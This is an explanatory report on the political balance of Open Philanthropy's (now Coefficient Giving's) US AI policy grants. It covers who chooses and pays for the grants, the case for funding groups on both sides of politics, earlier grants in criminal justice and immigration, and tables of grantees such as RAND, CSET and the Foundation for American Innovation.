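# Party balance in Open Philanthropy's US AI policy grants

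## Who chooses the grants, and whose money is it?

Open Philanthropy is a US organization that looks for and investigates giving opportunities, then advises wealthy donors on which ones to fund. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It works on many causes, including global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. Its AI governance work focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large-scale harm from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. It spends more on reducing that risk than any other philanthropy.

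Coefficient Giving staff wrote in the *Request for Proposals* on AI governance that they consider the subject "a bipartisan issue" and "welcome proposals from across the political spectrum", but critics have called the funding Democratic. Weighing these two descriptions requires knowing who picks each grant and who pays for it, which the phrase "Open Philanthropy funded it" oversimplifies.

### Good Ventures and the scale of the giving

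Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It stayed separate from the foundation because its staff wanted to advise other donors one day, which was also a key reason it later changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By the time of the name change, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion.

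Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation, so more than 99% of its giving followed Open Philanthropy's recommendations. It takes no unsolicited requests, so a policy group cannot bypass Open Philanthropy's staff and pitch to the foundation. The foundation and its adviser are legally separate, but the donors help govern the adviser. Tuna chairs the four-person board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz holds another seat, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The couple also covered the operating costs, according to the 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

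Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total funding for 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its funding for technical AI safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. For AI safety as a whole, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the organization's 2025 total at about $400 million across 226 grants, excluding any grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish. The next largest funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million.

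For 2026 the same compilers expect $1 billion, which is probably too high for AI alone. When Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in May 2026, it put AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together at "around $1 billion". AI is also only part of its giving. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) records another $1 billion for GiveWell's work. None of these totals separates out US AI policy, and technical research clearly takes a large share of the AI money.

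The mix of donors may soon change. Smith (2026) described the organization as a favorite of executives at the AI company Anthropic and a likely channel for their giving, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

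### The people who choose

Luke Muehlhauser ran the US AI policy grants until 2026, as head of the AI Governance and Policy team. In July 2026 Caleb Watney took over the US portfolio with a new team. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank and early grantee, and had earlier worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

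On average, each grantmaker on the catastrophic risk teams is responsible for more than $10 million a year, and Coefficient Giving said its biggest bottleneck was people rather than funding. Each grantmaker's judgment and personal connections therefore matter a lot.

### One grant from proposal to publication

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power, won a two-year grant of $11,510,081 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2025. The grant was general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit, and it followed an earlier grant in April 2024. The database entry, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, is only a few sentences long and does not describe the deliberations, but Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual steps for such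 a grant.

A grant starts with a proposal, or more often with a staff member who spots a possible grantee and arranges a conversation. Whom the staff know matters most at this stage. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Chris Bakerlee, who makes biosecurity grants, describes asking a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended a grant to the person the contact named. In AI policy, finding grantees this way would create a political slant even if nobody wanted one. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that most people in the field were personally left-of-center and had more left-of-center policy networks.

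An open call is the obvious corrective, and the AI governance team ran one until 25 January 2026. The first form took an hour and the full proposal two to six hours, and a first grant was typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year. But some of the rules favored established organizations. General support went to organizations with a proven record, and staff discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad missions. These rules are sensible for a funder, but in a field with few conservative groups, they make it harder for the first ones to get started. Since September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* has invited founders to launch AI safety initiatives, which may ease that problem.

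Before an investigation begins, senior staff receive a short write-up, unless the grant came through an open call or renews an earlier one at a similar size. The investigator then spends one to three months on the case and asks for about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Trevor Levin, who works on US policy from the Washington office, described a typical Tuesday: an hour's call with the applicant for a large grant, a conversation with an outside funder about looking into something together, a call with a grantee about what would count as success, and two hours on a write-up for the decision-makers. Levin tries to identify early the evidence most likely to change the verdict. If a proposal looks weak in an unfamiliar area, that evidence might come from a fifteen-minute call to the right expert. This is efficient, and it leaves the choice of expert to the investigator. A former Republican committee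 counsel might judge a conservative legal strategy differently than a university researcher would.

The write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two whether to recommend the grant. They have to judge whether the applicant's plan would lower the risk, and on policy questions that judgment is hard to separate from politics. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, Muehlhauser admitted he did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. When the evidence is that thin, a reviewer's judgment can depend largely on their prior view of regulation.

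Reviewers may also think ahead to what the donor will accept. Oliver Habryka, another participant in AI safety funding, argued in reply to Muehlhauser that staff need to stay aligned with Good Ventures, and will therefore tend to misjudge a grant's value wherever the foundation has strong views about reputation. Habryka is an outsider and is guessing, but this is an ordinary risk of advising one very large client. As a small exception, certain senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants without the standard approval, and under older rules Open Philanthropy let a program officer make up to 10% of grants this way.

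The donor decides only at this stage. Staff send a formal recommendation to a body that can pay, and that body does its own legal checks. In 2024, the median US nonprofit other than a university received its money 22 days later. Donors paid over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 formal recommendations made before Open Philanthropy published its older process guide, and most of the exceptions were cancellations that the grantee asked for. Staff know the donor's political preferences beforehand, including that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. A proposal that conflicts with those preferences may never reach the foundation as a formal recommendation, so the high payment rate doesn't prove that the donor is politically neutral.

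Publishing a grant is the last step, and it typically happens within a few months. In mid-2025 the organization stopped writing a summary page for most grants, but the databases still hold the vast majority of them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* mentions rare omissions, especially for grantees in sensitive political or legal settings. Open Philanthropy's earlier *Our process for publishing grant pages* was more explicit, explaining that some grantees work on "contentious political issues" and that publicity could help their opponents prepare. The few missing grants are therefore more likely than average to be political, which makes a conservative group's absence from the database weaker evidence than it seems that the group received no grant.

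### What "Open Philanthropy funded X" can mean

Formally, the organization recommends grants and another entity pays for them. The payer may be the Good Ventures Foundation, one of Coefficient Giving's own affiliates, or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which a donor suggests grants. This confuses grantees enough that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* opens by explaining why the money comes from a differently named body, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Anyone who searches tax filings for Good Ventures alone will miss some of these grants. *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025) notes that researchers know a lot about the money going into donor-advised funds but relatively little about what it ends up supporting.

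In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy also regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks, and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. These donors are independent and "decline most of our recommendations". The 99.5% approval rate seems to measure something different, since it covers grants that have cleared internal approval and gone to a paying body. The refusals come from donors whom staff have told about an opportunity, and who may well have heard about several others that month. If one of these donors agrees and pays directly, the grant may not appear in Coefficient Giving's databases.

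Habryka proposed that people drop the phrase "OP is funding X", and Muehlhauser agreed, adding that the AI governance team was already trying to. But they disagreed about how much of the money came from outside donors. Habryka put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95% or more, and Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly for AI governance. The raw totals published since then support Muehlhauser, since outside donors supplied about a fifth of the 2025 money. However, Habryka wanted to count only gifts that the advice had caused, and he allowed that AI governance might differ from the rest. Most of the outside money also went to causes other than AI; The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the first $300 million or so went mainly to global health. The split between Good Ventures and outside donors for US AI policy alone does not seem to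 be public.

### Political and legal terms

Coefficient Giving calls itself "nonpartisan", while InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy funders, calls it "left-of-center". Both could be right, because a nonpartisan organization is one with no ties to any party, regardless of whom it persuades.

Muehlhauser's 2020 essay begins with an example of bipartisan work from 1991, when two foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, who then wrote the law that paid for dismantling thousands of warheads.

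Funding is cross-partisan when a donor's grants, taken together, support groups with standing in different political camps. A donor who supported both the Progressive Policy Institute, which has an audience among centrist Democrats, and the R Street Institute, which argues for free markets and limited government, would be funding across party lines even if neither group ever spoke to the other side.

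A group can be called "right-of-center" because of how it describes itself, who works there or who listens to it, and these tests give different results. R Street describes itself as right-of-center. Horizon, a nonpartisan program that places fellows in policy jobs, does not, but Muehlhauser cited its regular dealings with Republicans as proof that Good Ventures pays for work with the right.

By law, a charity, or 501(c)(3), may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. An advocacy group, or 501(c)(4), may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as that work is not its main activity. Coefficient Giving's Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). A super PAC, which exists to influence elections, may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money.

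## Why would an AI safety funder want grantees in both political camps?

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest answer on 14 November 2024, during a dispute over whether Good Ventures would fund right-of-center work. Muehlhauser posted a list of corrections to what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk from AI through policy is "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal", but that work engaging conservative audiences is "especially urgent and neglected" because the field leans left.

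This is a claim about where the next dollar does the most good, and it doesn't imply any particular ratio of grantees between the two camps. It is also a little vague about what counts. A nonpartisan fellowship program whose fellows work for Republicans "engages conservative audiences", and so does a conservative think tank, but only the think tank has its own standing on the right. Muehlhauser said that almost all the US work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to several funders.

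Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organization's chief executive and president, added a second reason in 2025 in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They made "Ensure work in this domain remains bipartisan" one of the program's principles. They called attempts to frame safety in partisan terms a mistake, and said that "the structure of U.S. government policymaking" made it crucial to keep bipartisan support possible. The AI governance call for proposals, which welcomes the whole political spectrum, fits the same view.

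None of these texts explains in detail why the structure of government creates a need for conservative grantees, but the full argument would go roughly like this. Safeguards on AI have to last for years, and control of the White House will switch parties in that time. A federal law usually needs votes from both parties. If AI safety becomes one party's issue, politicians in the other party gain by opposing it. Since the field's contacts are mostly on the left, money spent building support on the right should achieve more than the same amount spent among people who already agree.

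### Is the goal really neutral?

There is decent evidence that AI safety has support in both political camps, at least among people who follow AI closely. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that people who fear an AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. He thought progressive critics of technology companies would struggle to believe those companies were about to build anything important. In May 2026 Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, jointly called for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models and tighter export controls on chips, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A month later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* rated it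 the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough.

But people can share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it. Mandatory audits give the government new powers over private companies, and someone who distrusts regulators has a reason to object even if they take the risk seriously. Berger and Oehlsen's position partly accommodates this objection, since they are typically skeptical of AI rules that do little about the worst risks. Conservatives who adopted that position would still have to accept a substantial role for government in the cases that matter most to the funder.

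### Lasting laws and votes from both parties

Support from both parties can help a policy last. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, while the Nunn-Lugar program for dismantling Soviet weapons was still running more than twenty years after it began. In remarks quoted in a footnote to Muehlhauser's 2020 essay on Open Philanthropy's site, Nunn recalled that Lugar had "tremendous influence on the Republican side" and that the two of them built a consensus among senators in three to four weeks. Muehlhauser cited the program only as an example of technology governance having a large effect, but it also shows how a partner with influence in the other party can help build support for a policy.

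The comparison is limited evidence, however, because Nunn-Lugar was a law and Biden's order was not, and that difference could explain their fates better than who supported them. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, is also a counterexample, since it passed without Republican votes in 2010 and survived a determined attempt to repeal it in 2017. By then, millions of people had insurance to lose. A rule that makes AI companies test for dangerous capabilities has no comparable group of beneficiaries, because few people would notice its absence until something went wrong. So AI safeguards probably need support from both parties more than health insurance did.

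The same law is central to the best-known argument against the premise about Congress. *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* (Teles, Hurlburt and Schmitt, 2014), published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes how foundations spent years preparing for a bipartisan health reform. In 2007 nine Republicans had signed on to legislation much like the eventual bill, but none of that support lasted. A campaign called Health Care for America Now helped pass the law by mobilizing supporters in something close to a partisan fight, with considerable money from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. The article concludes that pundits who say nothing gets done without bipartisan support "no longer have the evidence on their side", and advises funders to be ready, almost always, to work mainly with allies in one party.

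This serious challenge should lower confidence in the idea that every important law needs both parties, but it doesn't refute the premise. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the health law got them because Democrats briefly held exactly 60 seats. Budget measures can pass with a simple majority, but most AI safety standards wouldn't qualify. The article's other examples, such as climate legislation and immigration reform, failed for lack of Republican votes. Those failures show that courting centrists often doesn't work, but not that a party with fewer than 60 seats can pass such laws without votes from the other party.

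Teles and his co-writers argue that issues became partisan through a series of changes after the 1970s. The parties sorted themselves by ideology, and party leaders took control of the agenda and then pressed interest groups to pick a side. As a result, centrist experts and endorsements lost much of their value. In their view, the people who can still protect an issue are those with unquestioned credentials at either end of the spectrum, because they can tell their own side that a position is acceptable. They call coalitions anchored by such people "transpartisan".

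Their main example is prison reform. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, launched the Right on Crime initiative on the premise that conservatives should distrust prisons as they do other government programs. Newt Gingrich and Ed Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, vouched that its proposals were conservative. Supporters relied on reasons that liberals rarely gave, including lower spending and opposition to public employee unions, and did not coordinate publicly with reformers on the left.

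If this is right, the argument for durability supports cross-partisan funding, with some grantees who belong to the right, more strongly than it supports funding more groups that are neutral. Nonpartisan groups that meet with both parties would fit Berger and Oehlsen's word "bipartisan", but they would include few people who can make a position safe for other conservatives to hold.

### What voters in each party think

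Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI. In a Pew survey from June 2025, reposted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. A year after the Pew survey, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans, 71% of Democrats and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. People in both parties also want more AI regulation, according to *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026).

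The parties differ more, though, on whether government has done enough to regulate AI than on regulation in the abstract. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, majorities of both parties said it had done too little, but the share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China, and Democrats favored a slower pace more than Republicans did. Voters were split on who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

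Trust in the regulator also depends on party, and perhaps on who is president. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively (Tech Brew, 2025). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The simplest explanation is that people trust regulation more when their own party would be doing it. If so, these numbers could flip again after the next presidential election, which is a reason to want supporters on both sides before it happens.

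The least favorable evidence for the funder's strategy comes from Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September 2026. It found that 64% of likely voters favored regulating AI, up from 61% in March, and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. Political scientists call this "issue ownership", meaning that voters trust one party more to handle a subject, and the third premise warns about it. But the advantage may have little to do with AI in particular. Rasmussen also had Democrats well ahead in its midterm forecast that month, and leading on national security, so some of the advantage probably reflects broader support for the party at the time.

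Together, the polls suggest that a Republican politician could support AI safeguards without defying Republican voters. They don't show whether those voters would reward that support, or would care more about AI than about taxes or immigration. Agreement among voters gives conservative advocates an opportunity to argue for safeguards, but someone still has to make that argument.

### The precedents in criminal justice and immigration

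Open Philanthropy had tried this approach in two other programs, and it was unusually frank about its reasoning on its grant pages. The amounts below come from those pages and from Good Ventures' list of grants.

| Award | Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $206,000 | Open Philanthropy |
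| August 2018 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $212,000 | Good Ventures |
| October 2019 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $225,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | American Conservative Union Foundation | $150,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2015 | Niskanen Center | $360,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2018 | Niskanen Center | $400,000 | Good Ventures |
| January 2020 | Niskanen Center | $200,000 | Good Ventures |

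The American Conservative Union is clearly right-of-center. It hosts CPAC, the largest annual gathering of conservative activists. The grants paid for a criminal justice project led by Pat Nolan, a conservative Republican and evangelical Christian who had served time in prison. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the criminal justice program, asked Nolan for a proposal in the fall of 2015. Nolan had no personal staff, so the first grant provided $150,000 for an assistant, including benefits, along with $50,000 for social media work. On the page for that grant, Open Philanthropy staff wrote that Nolan had been central to building bipartisan consensus, and that more conservative voices had a reasonable chance of helping reforms pass.

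They also listed doubts that Nolan's center might spend its time on reforms that conservatives liked but that would hardly reduce the prison population, and that its host held views the funder disagreed with. Nolan assured them that the center ran very independently of its host. They made the grant and renewed it four times. The 2021 grant, to the renamed Nolan Center for Justice, was meant, like the first, to build support for reform among conservative policymakers and the conservative base.

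A spokesperson for Coefficient Giving later cited this work when Fox News (2026) criticized the organization for funding progressive causes, noting that Congress passed the First Step Act, a federal prison and sentencing reform that Trump signed in 2018, while the grants were running. The grants could have helped, but the timing doesn't show how much Nolan's center contributed. Fox put the American Conservative Union's total at $612,000, but the five grants in the table add up to $993,000. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the $130 million that Fox counted for criminal justice reform, most of which went to progressive groups. One of them, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, received $11.75 million. The precedent shows that the funder was willing to support a prominent conservative institution, but its funding was far from balanced.

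The Niskanen Center is harder to classify. Jerry Taylor, who had spent years at the libertarian Cato Institute, founded it in 2014 as a libertarian think tank. Its early priorities included a carbon tax and cuts to military spending, which few Republicans in Congress would have shared. It had better access to Republicans on immigration than those priorities suggest, because its policy analyst, David Bier, had handled the subject for Raúl Labrador, a House Republican involved in negotiations over a broad reform. Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was enough that both organizations wanted more immigration, even though Niskanen's reason was human liberty and their own was human welfare. They listed as a risk that funding a libertarian think tank "could conceivably compromise our reputation" with people of other political persuasions.

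Niskanen's second grant is the closest example of the durability argument in practice. By January 2018, Open Philanthropy's staff no longer expected much federal progress on immigration for several years. They renewed the grant anyway, mainly so that Niskanen could keep developing relationships and ideas "in advance of any future opportunities for progress", according to Open Philanthropy's page. A funder that starts building relationships with a party only after it takes power will usually be too late. The 2020 award, however, was an exit grant to support the immigration team for one more year.

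In both programs, the funder approached someone who already wanted the policy for their own reasons. Finding a conservative to play Nolan's role in AI policy would be harder if few conservatives want such policy yet.

### Objections

Conservatives may decide that a group funded by liberals has been bought. Something like this happened to Creation Care, an effort to win evangelical support for climate legislation. Richard Cizik, a vice president of the National Association of Evangelicals, recruited other evangelical leaders with help from mainstream foundations. Conservative activists forced Cizik out and paid for a campaign that portrayed environmentalism as an attack on religion and the free market. Teles and his colleagues blame the funders for misjudging evangelical politics, in which the association was a minor player, and for sending allies against an interest that the rest of the conservative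 coalition considered vital.

Right on Crime also had mainstream money, from the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it prospered. Pew kept a low profile, and the conservatives involved were strong enough to defend themselves. Coefficient Giving can copy only part of this approach because it publishes most of its grants. Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, proposed another solution in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). They argued that a policy group's sources of money affect its influence, that right-of-center groups benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders", and that many top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. This is a sensible reply, but it weakens the case for funding these groups through Good Ventures, because if the donor's identity matters that much, the best thing Coefficient Giving can do for some conservative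 groups is to find them a different donor.

A second worry is that party balance will displace merit, so that weak conservative groups win grants over stronger neutral ones. The written rules give little sign of this. The criteria in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals included an applicant's strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, track record, judgment, handling of risks and cost-effectiveness, but not party. In follow-up comments on 19 November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work on AI risk, but that after years of searching his team had found only a few opportunities that met its standard. Access to Republicans can also be a merit. If a bill needs Republican votes, a group that Republican staff trust has a better plan for passing it than an equally expert group they ignore.

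The main problem with this reply is that the supply of good conservative applicants isn't fixed. Habryka objected that founders respond to what they expect funders to do. If they believe the largest donor is reluctant to fund right-of-center groups, and know that the other donors decline most recommendations, fewer of them will start such groups. Funding patterns would then have partly caused the shortage that Muehlhauser observed. Habryka also suspected that Muehlhauser's team rarely met the people who could do this work. Muehlhauser answered that the team had consistently found money for the good opportunities that did appear. Both accounts are consistent with a record of few conservative grantees, so the record alone can't show which is right.

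The last objection is that a group that wants to keep its funder welcome in both parties might avoid criticizing either. Practitioners interviewed for an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy complained that grantees often can't challenge their funders' beliefs, even when they have evidence. Muehlhauser defended Open Philanthropy by saying it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. Several grantees regularly criticized the leading AI companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare. Berger and Oehlsen cited two groups they had funded whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

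These are good examples of intellectual independence, but they mostly concern disagreement about risk or companies, and partisan disagreement is a harder test. A conservative grantee may need to attack a Democratic bill to keep its standing on the right, and a progressive one may need to attack a Republican president. Funding both camps only works if the funder can tolerate these attacks, even on politicians the donor supports.

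## Which US AI policy groups got money, and where do they stand politically?

Up to September 2025, Open Philanthropy's public grant records contain one clearly right-of-center AI policy group, the Foundation for American Innovation, and no openly progressive ones. Most of the money went to think tanks and training programs that call themselves nonpartisan. The table lists the main US recipients. The amounts are minimums because several recipients received other awards. Most of the amounts come from grant pages published by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and a few from copies on Longterm Wiki.

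| Group | Awards | Purpose | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 (June 2023); $423,500 exit grant (July 2024) | Policy research and advocacy on AI safety | Right-of-center think tank |
| Institute for Progress | $9,341,660 (three grants over three years) | General support, filed under innovation policy | Nonpartisan think tank |
| RAND | $10.5 million (2023); $6 million (August 2024); $10 million (September 2025) | Gifts spent at its president's discretion; later, tests of AI systems | Nonpartisan research organization |
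| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million (January 2019), with more later | Research and advice for government | Nonpartisan center at Georgetown University |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $5,149,398 (July 2022); $8,324,325 (June 2025) | AI policy and governance | Bipartisan think tank |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $597,717 (March 2022); $443,732 (April 2025) | AI governance research | Nonpartisan think tank |
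| Wilson Center | $400,000 and $291,214 (before 2022); $2,023,322 (January 2022) | AI policy seminars and training | Nonpartisan policy forum |
| Technology Policy Fellowship, forerunner of Horizon | $2,869,940 (January 2022) | Training and placing policy fellows | Nonpartisan program |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $3,011,895 (January 2024); $11,510,081 (April 2025) | Salaries and operations, then general support | AI policy think tank |
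| SeedAI | $1,500,000; $1,610,178 (March 2025) | AI policy work, then general support | Nonprofit for wider access to AI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3 million (2024) | General support | Advocacy group seeking bipartisan support |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3 million (2024) | General support | Nonprofit for AI research and education |

### The one right-of-center grantee

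The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), called Lincoln Network until 2023, is a technology think tank whose strongest ties are with conservatives. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for its research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records a second award of $423,500 in July 2024 for the same work. This was an exit grant, a last grant that gives a grantee time to replace the funder's support.

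Neither page gives a reason for the exit. An exit grant alone doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was uncomfortable with a group's politics, because the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group not generally seen as conservative, also got one, for $1,866,559 in October 2023. The grant covered about a year of the center's operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*.

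FAI's two awards total $976,000. The April 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was nearly 12 times that amount, RAND's 2023 gift was almost 11 times, the 2025 grant to CNAS was more than 8 times, and CSET's launch grant was 56 times. The gap remains large on an annual basis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was to receive about $5.8 million a year for two years, while FAI received roughly half a million a year if its money also lasted about two years.

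Some of this gap reflects the groups' scope rather than their politics. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy works only on AI, so Open Philanthropy could fund the whole organization. FAI has a wider agenda, and Open Philanthropy was funding one part of it. Carnegie, a famous and much older think tank that also works on many other issues, is a fairer comparison. Its two awards in the table total $1,041,449, about as much as FAI received.

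The groups differed more in their later funding. Carnegie received new support in April 2025 and CNAS received a larger grant than before, while FAI's second grant was its last in this period. That exit grant came six months before President Trump returned to office, which matters if the purpose of funding conservative groups is to have working relationships in place before a party takes power.

### Where most of the money went

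RAND is a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Its president, Jason Matheny, had unusual freedom to decide how to spend the $10.5 million gift. He divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China and a fund for work on emerging technology and security, according to Open Philanthropy. He had the same freedom with the $6 million gift in August 2024, which he put into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. The September 2025 gift instead provides three years of funding for one RAND project, Canary, which develops ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the findings with policymakers, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND*.

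A discretionary gift is hard to place politically from the grant record because the funder is trusting a person's judgment, and that person makes the important choices after the money arrives.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 grant was almost four times its January 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan* also lists $828,049 for the institute, with the same stated purpose as the January 2024 grant. The table omits this amount because it could be a separate grant from April 2024 or an older figure for the January grant, which Open Philanthropy revised in July 2024.

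Several grants paid to train people who worked in policy or would later do so. In 2020 Open Philanthropy cited its support for CSET and the Wilson Center as examples of funding to improve AI training and advice for governments and companies. The Wilson Center's seminar series was meant to inform decisions in Washington and "identify and empower influential experts", according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*. The Technology Policy Fellowship also paid for people's jobs, with money going to individual fellows and some of their host organizations, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Horizon, a separate nonprofit, later took over this kind of program.

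Two smaller awards fit the same pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology received $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips. The Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to build AI law as an academic field, received $846,265, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy*. Neither group has an obvious party affiliation, and export controls had supporters in both parties.

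Carnegie's 2025 grant came through the open call for AI governance proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. It funds a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. Carnegie had also received money from the same funder three years earlier, but a single grant is little evidence of who else applied.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation and its near namesake

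Open Philanthropy made separate grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), each for $3 million of general support over two years, for a total of $6 million. The names are similar and the terms are identical, but the grants have separate rows in Open Philanthropy's database, and each organization has its own page and description. Open Philanthropy calls ARI a "nonprofit advocacy organization", while its page *Center for Responsible Innovation* lists CRI's work as issue promotion, policy research and educational programming.

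This looks like a common arrangement in Washington, in which an advocacy group that can lobby freely has a sister charity for research and education. ARI is a 501(c)(4) and has spent $2.1 million on lobbying, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Splitting the money between the two groups would let the funder support both kinds of work without asking a charity to lobby more than the law allows.

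Of the groups in the table, ARI is also the most like a political campaign. It wants Congress to regulate AI and seeks votes from both parties, so supporters can call it bipartisan. Urwin notes in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, which critics can cite to call the group Democratic.

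### The groups that are missing

Searches of Open Philanthropy's grant database for the R Street Institute, the Niskanen Center, the Mercatus Center and the American Enterprise Institute turn up no AI policy grants. All four are well-known institutions that are, or began as, libertarian or conservative. Open Philanthropy could have made a grant to another conservative group that these searches missed. But these four are among the most natural candidates for a funder that wants expert partners on the right, and Open Philanthropy already knew Niskanen well from its immigration program.

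The closest thing to an exception is a 2016 grant that had little to do with Congress. Open Philanthropy gave $277,435 to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, to analyze how AI might develop if it came from the steady accumulation of many separate pieces of software. Hanson has many libertarian readers, and the Mercatus Center is at the same university. However, Good Ventures' *George Mason University* describes a research project about future scenarios, and nothing in it suggests outreach to Republicans.

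Openly progressive groups are also missing from the AI grant lists of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, though other foundations fund such groups to work on AI. For example, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for TechEquity, which wants to hold technology companies accountable for how widely prosperity is shared, and $3 million for a public education project led by the research institute Data & Society. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* includes what is probably the closest match, $636,000 for the Tony Blair Institute in November 2024. The institute's founder is a former Labour prime minister, but it is a British organization with a centrist reputation.

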